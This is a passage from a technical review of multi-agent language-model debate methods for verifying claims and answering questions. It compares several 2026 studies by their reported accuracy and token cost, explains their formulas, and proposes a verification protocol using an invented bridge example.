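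The researchers used 500 true-or-false claims from each of three question sets, with no retrieved evidence. The ART results below use one argument on each side.

| Method | Medical claims | StrategyQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct answer | 54.5% | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, step-by-step reasoning | 64.6% | 73.6% | 70.4% |
| ART, 8B writes and 70B judges | 63.6% | 71.4% | 75.6% |
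| ART, 70B writes and judges | 69.0% | 75.8% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, direct answer | 76.0% | 81.0% | 81.6% |

ART does well against a small model that answers directly, but it uses a much larger model as its judge. Asking that judge directly for a verdict was more accurate than every version of ART that Wadhwa and colleagues report. When the 8B model judged its own arguments, it did worse than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning on all three sets. ART also has no neutral verdict, and its judge rewards persuasiveness, which can mislead. Its advantage is that people can inspect and contest its verdict.

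### Naming a ground before switching

Researchers tested the remaining remedies on other tasks. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, June 2026) introduced the Grounded Debate Protocol, which changes only the prompts. Each agent writes a claim and a ground, which is a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline that supports the claim. After reading its peers' responses, it must agree with, disagree with or extend a specific claim of theirs, and it must give its own ground for any disagreement. An agent may change its answer only if a peer offers a more compelling ground or if it finds a factual error in its own reasoning, so it may not switch just because the other two agents disagree.

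Wang and Yang had three copies of a model answer about 500 questions from each of two medical question sets. They scored how similar the copies' reasons were when they chose the same answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. With Qwen2.5-72B, ordinary debate scored 0.892 and 0.881 on the two sets, and the grounded protocol scored 0.952 and 0.953. The grounded protocol was less accurate than ordinary debate by 2.4 percentage points on both sets and by 6.0 points in a test of Llama-3.3-70B on 100 questions, but none of these differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

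Similar reasons are weak evidence that agents reached their answers independently. Agents that must respond to one another's claims will tend to repeat them, and an agent that gives in to the majority can copy the majority's reasons as well as its answer. Among the 50 correct cases with the least similar reasons, Wang and Yang found 11 on one set and 15 on the other in which an agent in ordinary debate adopted the majority's answer without giving any reasoning. The grounded protocol had no such cases, but its format requires a reason, so a conforming agent would have supplied one.

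The accuracy figures don't show whether the rule blocked harmful changes, useful corrections or both. The comparison included a vote of three independent agents but not one agent working alone. The models also drew their grounds from memory, with no source to check them against. In claim verification, an agent could instead cite the number of an evidence sentence, and a program could at least confirm that the sentence exists.

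The protocol did make factual conflicts easier to see. Contradictory premises appeared in 12 and 15 of the 50 least similar cases, compared with 2 and 1 in ordinary debate. A person reviewing the verdict could check those contradictions first.

### Choosing which peers each agent reads

In *Group Perspective Matters*, published in August, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) describe DEAR, a method that limits what agents read. After each round, a program measures how similar each agent's conclusion and reasoning are to every other agent's. A controller uses these similarities to decide which peers' responses each agent will see next. A second controller adjusts how random each agent's writing is. Both controllers learn from whether the group's final answer is correct, while the language models stay unchanged.

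The program also calculates an uncertainty for each agent. With V agents, it is:

u = V / (V + sum of the agent's similarities to its peers)

If one of three agents has similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the others, its uncertainty is 3 / 4.4 = 0.68. An agent less similar to the others has a higher uncertainty, whether or not it is right.

The table gives averages over four mathematics sets and four question-answering sets for Qwen3-8B.

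| Method | Mathematics | Tokens | Other questions | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one answer | 62.3% | 1,500 | 61.7% | 800 |
| One agent, vote of 16 answers | 66.6% | 23,700 | 66.9% | 11,900 |
| Vote among agents | 65.2% | 4,500 | 68.2% | 3,000 |
| Ordinary debate | 65.3% | 33,500 | 65.5% | 24,300 |
| DEAR | 72.3% | 10,900 | 73.7% | 7,600 |

DEAR was more accurate than the vote of 16 answers and used fewer tokens. This is a strong result, although DEAR's controllers were trained on labelled questions and the vote had no training. Part of the gain may come from adjusting randomness, which could also help a single agent. However, in tests that removed one part at a time, removing peer selection reduced performance most. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, DEAR also beat ordinary debate by 13.3 points on mathematics and 6.6 on other questions, but Wu and colleagues don't report results for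 a vote or a single agent in that comparison.

Higher accuracy suggests that the controller lets enough useful corrections through, at least when all agents have the same question and material. This is harder when the evidence is split among agents. In the Ray Donovan example, the agent with the refuting sentence disagrees with everyone else, just as an agent that had misread its sentence would. The controller can't tell the two apart by similarity, so it might cut off the only agent that could correct the group.

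### A written record of belief

Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, take the updating of beliefs away from the language model. A model extracts arguments from each message, a scorer rates their strength, and a formula calculates the agent's stance S, from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour). The agent then writes its next message to fit that stance:

L = Σ pᵢ ln(1 + sᵢγᵢ)

S = 2 / (1 + e^(−L)) − 1

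Here, p is +1 for a supporting argument and −1 for an opposing one, and s is the argument's strength from 0 to 1. For arguments the agent held at the start, γ is the anchoring a, and for later ones it is the uptake u. L is the log odds in favour of the statement.

Suppose an agent checks whether cyclists may ride across Tarn Bridge, with a and u both set to 0.8. The strengths here are invented.

| Event | Change in L | L | S |
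|---|---|---|---|
| The agent starts with the cycle path, strength 0.5 | +0.336 | 0.336 | +0.17 |
| A peer cites the signs telling cyclists to dismount, strength 0.9 | −0.542 | −0.206 | −0.10 |
| Another peer repeats the point about the signs | 0 | −0.206 | −0.10 |

The repetition changes nothing because the engine keeps only the stronger of two near-duplicate arguments. Without that rule, S would fall to −0.36. A majority therefore can't change the result just by repeating an argument, and every change of stance has a recorded cause.

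The formula suits opinions better than verdicts. An argument can at most double or halve the odds, even with a and u at their maximum of 1. One conclusive refutation would halve them, but two different supporting arguments of strength 0.5 would multiply them by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so the agent would still lean towards "supported". A stance of zero can mean that there is no evidence or that the evidence conflicts. The scorer rates how good an argument is, which can include rhetoric, so a well-written but irrelevant argument might still move the stance.

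In 15-round debates about compulsory voting, GPT-4o-mini began strongly in favour and faced a series of counter-arguments. Its final stance was +0.81 with uptake set to 0.2 and −0.49 with uptake set to 1. Uptake therefore controls how far an agent moves, but a low setting makes the agent resist good evidence as much as bad. In other debates, pairs of agents with the engine ended 0.53 apart, compared with 1.12 for pairs that were only told to reconsider. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the engine makes verdicts more accurate, or compare it with a single agent that has all the evidence.

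### Diverse first answers and stated confidence

A debate is more likely to find the right answer if at least one agent starts with it. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sample ten answers and start the debate with five chosen to include as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of questions on which at least one agent started with the right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B.

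They also trained the models to state their confidence from 0 to 10 and to consider their peers' confidence. In Choi and colleagues' urn model, debate adds nothing on average, but using confidence this way changes that. Suppose three agents each hold seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one. If each right answer adds 1.6 balls because agents state it more confidently, and each wrong one adds 1.2, the expected share for the right answer rises from 0.70 to about 0.72. The theorem behind this gain assumes that confident answers are more often right, so training has to make that true.

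The accuracies below are averages over six benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Vote of five answers | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate with diverse first answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Debate with both | 76.0% | 70.8% |

A control that was given diverse first answers and trained to combine answers without the confidence reward scored 74.0% and 70.0%. Confidence therefore accounted for 2.0 and 0.8 points of the full method's scores. Starting from the same first answers, Qwen agents with trained confidence corrected more mistakes and kept more right answers than agents in an ordinary debate, so the method did more than make them keep their first answers. However, five agents debating for five rounds made far more model calls than the vote of five, and Zhu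 and colleagues do not report a vote with the same number of calls.

Starting a debate from deliberately diverse answers may not suit claim verification. Suppose ten readings of a claim give eight verdicts of "refuted", one of "supported" and one of "neutral". Choosing the five most varied answers keeps only three of "refuted". The right verdict must be among them, since all three options are present, but the selection discards most of the evidence that "refuted" was the stable reading. Giving agents different evidence sentences or search results would probably be more useful than selecting for different verdicts.

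### Overturning a majority

Some systems let the debate finish and then decide whether the minority was right. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) ran debates among GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,754 questions. The agents ended split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of those.

The researchers trained a small classifier to recognise those cases from 22 features of the debate, such as whether the minority kept its position and added new arguments. GPT-4o supplied eight of the features by rating the reasoning.

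| Who decides | Right minorities accepted | Wrong minorities accepted | Reported change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |
| GPT-4o, reading the whole debate | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Always the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |

(The reported losses may be too large. The 511 are all the splits in which the minority was wrong, and in some of them the majority may have been wrong too, so switching would have cost nothing.)

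The classifier recovered less than a quarter of the correct minorities, but it rarely sided with a wrong one. Without GPT-4o's ratings, it still gained 1.4 points. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each dataset using the same predictions that they then scored, which probably overstates the gain. With one threshold for all the datasets, the best gain was 1.1 points. Setting the threshold for a new task would also require labelled disagreements.

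He and colleagues do not compare the result with the best single agent. The largest gain was on school mathematics, where the classifier raised accuracy from 70.8% to 78.8%, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 93.2% on school mathematics in Wynn and colleagues' test. The questions differ, but part of the gain may come from correcting a group that did worse than one of its members. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (November 2026) uses a stricter baseline, comparing the combined answer with each model's own majority vote.

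### A protocol for one claim and six sentences

The following protocol combines the more promising steps. The claim is "Cyclists may ride across Tarn Bridge", and the evidence is invented:

1. The bridge opened in 1934.
2. A cycle path runs along the north bank.
3. Signs at both ends require cyclists to dismount.
4. A visitors' leaflet from 1998 describes riding across the bridge.
5. The council put up the signs in 2015.
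6. The bridge is 140 metres long.

The claim is refuted. Sentence 4 supports it, but sentences 3 and 5 together show that a newer rule has replaced the practice in the leaflet.

| Step | What happens here | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A. One model reads all six sentences five times, in a different order each time, and cites sentence numbers for its verdict | Three readings answer "supported", citing 4, and two answer "refuted", citing 3 | Experiments on claims support full evidence and repeated readings. Citing numbers is an inference |
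| B. The system saves the vote and runs any outside check before the readings are shared | The three-to-two vote marks the claim as doubtful | Experiments on code |
| C. If all five readings agree and cite the same evidence, the system stops | They disagree, so it continues | Inference |
| D. Each reader sees all six sentences and a permanent list of the reasons given, but no names or vote counts | Sentence 5 stays visible, although it is neutral on its own | AmbiFC results favour a running record. Hiding the votes is an inference |
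| E. A reader may change its verdict only by citing a sentence it had overlooked or a mistake in its reading | The three readers that relied on the leaflet switch, citing 3 and 5 | Medical questions: more similar reasons, no gain in accuracy. Using it to protect verdicts is an inference |
| F. The readers vote again. If the result has changed, the system accepts it only when the new citations support it, and otherwise asks a person | "Refuted" wins five to none, and 3 and 5 justify the change | Inference |

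Step B follows Shu's advice to check answers before agents see one another's. Step E allows useful corrections, since a reader can always switch by citing evidence. But a reader can still follow the majority and then find a sentence to cite, so step F needs to check whether the cited sentences bear on the claim. The prank-website case in the Tribunal study shows that confirming a quotation is real isn't enough.

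A disputed claim takes ten readings plus the final check, so a fair test would compare the protocol with a vote of at least ten separate readings of the same six sentences, and with five readers that revise privately. It would also count verdicts that changed from wrong to right separately from those that changed from right to wrong, because a rule that prevents both kinds of change could leave accuracy the same.
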